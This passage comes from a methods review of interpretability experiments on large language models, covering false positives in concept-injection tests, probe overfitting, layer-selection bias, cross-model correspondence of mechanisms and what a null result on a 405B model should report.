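Replications can also find effects that aren't there, and many of the same controls apply. In the injection experiments, the usual worry is that the model tends to say "yes". Lederman and Mahowald saw no false reports in 50 runs of Llama without an injection, but that only puts the false-positive rate below 5.8%. Llama reported 4.3% of real injections at layer 70, which is below that limit, so the controls don't show that any of those reports were genuine. At layer 30 it reported 31.7%, which is too many for ordinary false positives to explain.

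Control questions need the same care as the main question. When asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, Qwen3-235B answered "no" without steering but "yes" in 22.7% of trials under steering. This may be related to its tendency to guess "apple". *Introspection or entropy* avoids some of this problem by comparing the scores of "yes" and "no" instead of the final answers.

A probe can score well because it learned something other than the intended property. David and colleagues built malicious-prompt probes using 29 public datasets, and the probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 on held-out prompts from those datasets. When the researchers left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on it, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even on prompts without typos. Some of the original score presumably came from features that distinguish one dataset from another. Anyone who finds a near-perfect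 probe on a 400B-class model should test it on data from a different source before comparing it with probes on smaller models.

Selecting the best layer inflates results, and the inflation grows with the number of layers. Suppose a probe with no real signal is tested on 50 items at each layer. Its accuracy will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 7 points. If the layers were independent, the best of 32 would score about 65% on average and the best of 126 about 68%. Neighbouring layers are very similar, which reduces the bias, but a larger model can still appear slightly better because it has more layers to choose from.

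Wiryadi reduced this risk by choosing the layer with cross-validation on training data and then testing on code from other projects. The average AUROC over the five models fell from 0.84 during selection to 0.81 on the new code, and for one model it fell from 0.85 to 0.77. In their study of 36 models, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues report the mean over layers next to the best layer, which at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of layer.

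### What should carry over to a larger model

A null result means little unless the small-model finding implies something definite about the large model. Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the field lacks principles for deciding what a finding in one model implies about another, and lists five ways mechanisms in two models can correspond. The right-hand column gives the evidence on larger models.

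| Correspondence | What it claims | Evidence from larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the same job | Llama-3.1-405B tracks beliefs by lookback, as the 70B model does |
| Relational | The components connect in the same way | The binding and answer steps both appear at 405B |
| Positional | The components sit at the same absolute or relative depth | Best injection layer at relative depth 0.24 in Llama-3.1-405B, 0.60 in Gemma3-27B |
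| Developmental | The components form at the same point in training | No test at 405B, since Meta released only finished versions |
| Configurational | The components occupy the same region of weight or activation space | Llama-3-70B itself uses different subspaces for one kind of label on two datasets |

Trott tested part of this scheme on a simple kind of attention head that attends to the immediately preceding token, using Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained from nine random starting points. At every size, the heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, though somewhat earlier and more sharply in the larger models. Their positions varied much more than their timing, even between models that differed only in their random starting point. This evidence is limited, because Trott measured where the heads attend but not what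 they contribute, and Llama-3.1-405B is about a thousand times larger than the biggest of these models. Still, if position isn't stable between two copies of the same small model, matching layers by relative depth across families is a weak basis for a prediction.

This changes how to interpret the null result from the 405B injection experiment. Layer 84 was chosen by relative depth, with some support from pilot runs at smaller scale. The failure there, and at layers 70 to 100, is fairly good evidence against the claim that the ability to report injected concepts is located about two thirds of the way through any large model. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that Llama can report them at all.

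It is still reasonable to expect some similarity between models. Trott notes a hypothesis that larger models trained on more data converge on similar representations. If they do, their mechanisms might converge too. Ronge and colleagues had to assume a weaker version, that models with similar tasks, data and architecture end up with similar features, to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Both assumptions support claims about functions and relations between components better than claims about a particular layer or vector.

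### What a null result should report

A null result on a 400B-class model needs a positive control, an effect that the same code should detect if it works. The 405B injection null had a partial one. Strong steering made Llama write about the injected concept, which proves that the vector reached the model, but the experiment included no case in which Llama was known to report an injection. Lederman and Mahowald's work now supplies candidates, since "personality", "forest" and "genius" were among the ten concepts that Llama detected most often. A new run could begin by injecting these three at layer 30. If Llama reported none of them, the problem would probably lie in the software, the scoring or the copy of the weights.

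The same code should also be run on a smaller sibling at the same precision. For Llama-3.1-405B, that is the 70B model, or the 8B model if it shows the effect. A sibling that lacks the effect can't serve as a control, so Llama-3.1-8B can't be used for the belief stories, which it could not answer. A model from another family can be used instead. For injected concepts, Qwen3-235B is a good choice because it reports injections more often than Llama does.

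The report should show results for every layer and strength tested, with each strength expressed as a share of the residual norm, and give the number of coherent replies at each setting. The tested layers need to cover the whole network. The report should also include the raw replies so that others can rescore them.

The last requirement is to report a confidence bound, the size of effect the experiment could have detected, and the unit that counts as independent. In concept-injection experiments, that unit is the concept. Testing 60 concepts once each at 13 layers and four strengths would take 3,120 trials, about an eighth of what Lederman and Mahowald ran on the same model. With zero successes at a given layer and strength, the upper confidence bound on the success rate there would be 4.9%. If the true rate there were 12.9%, the chance of seeing no successes would be less than one in a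 thousand.
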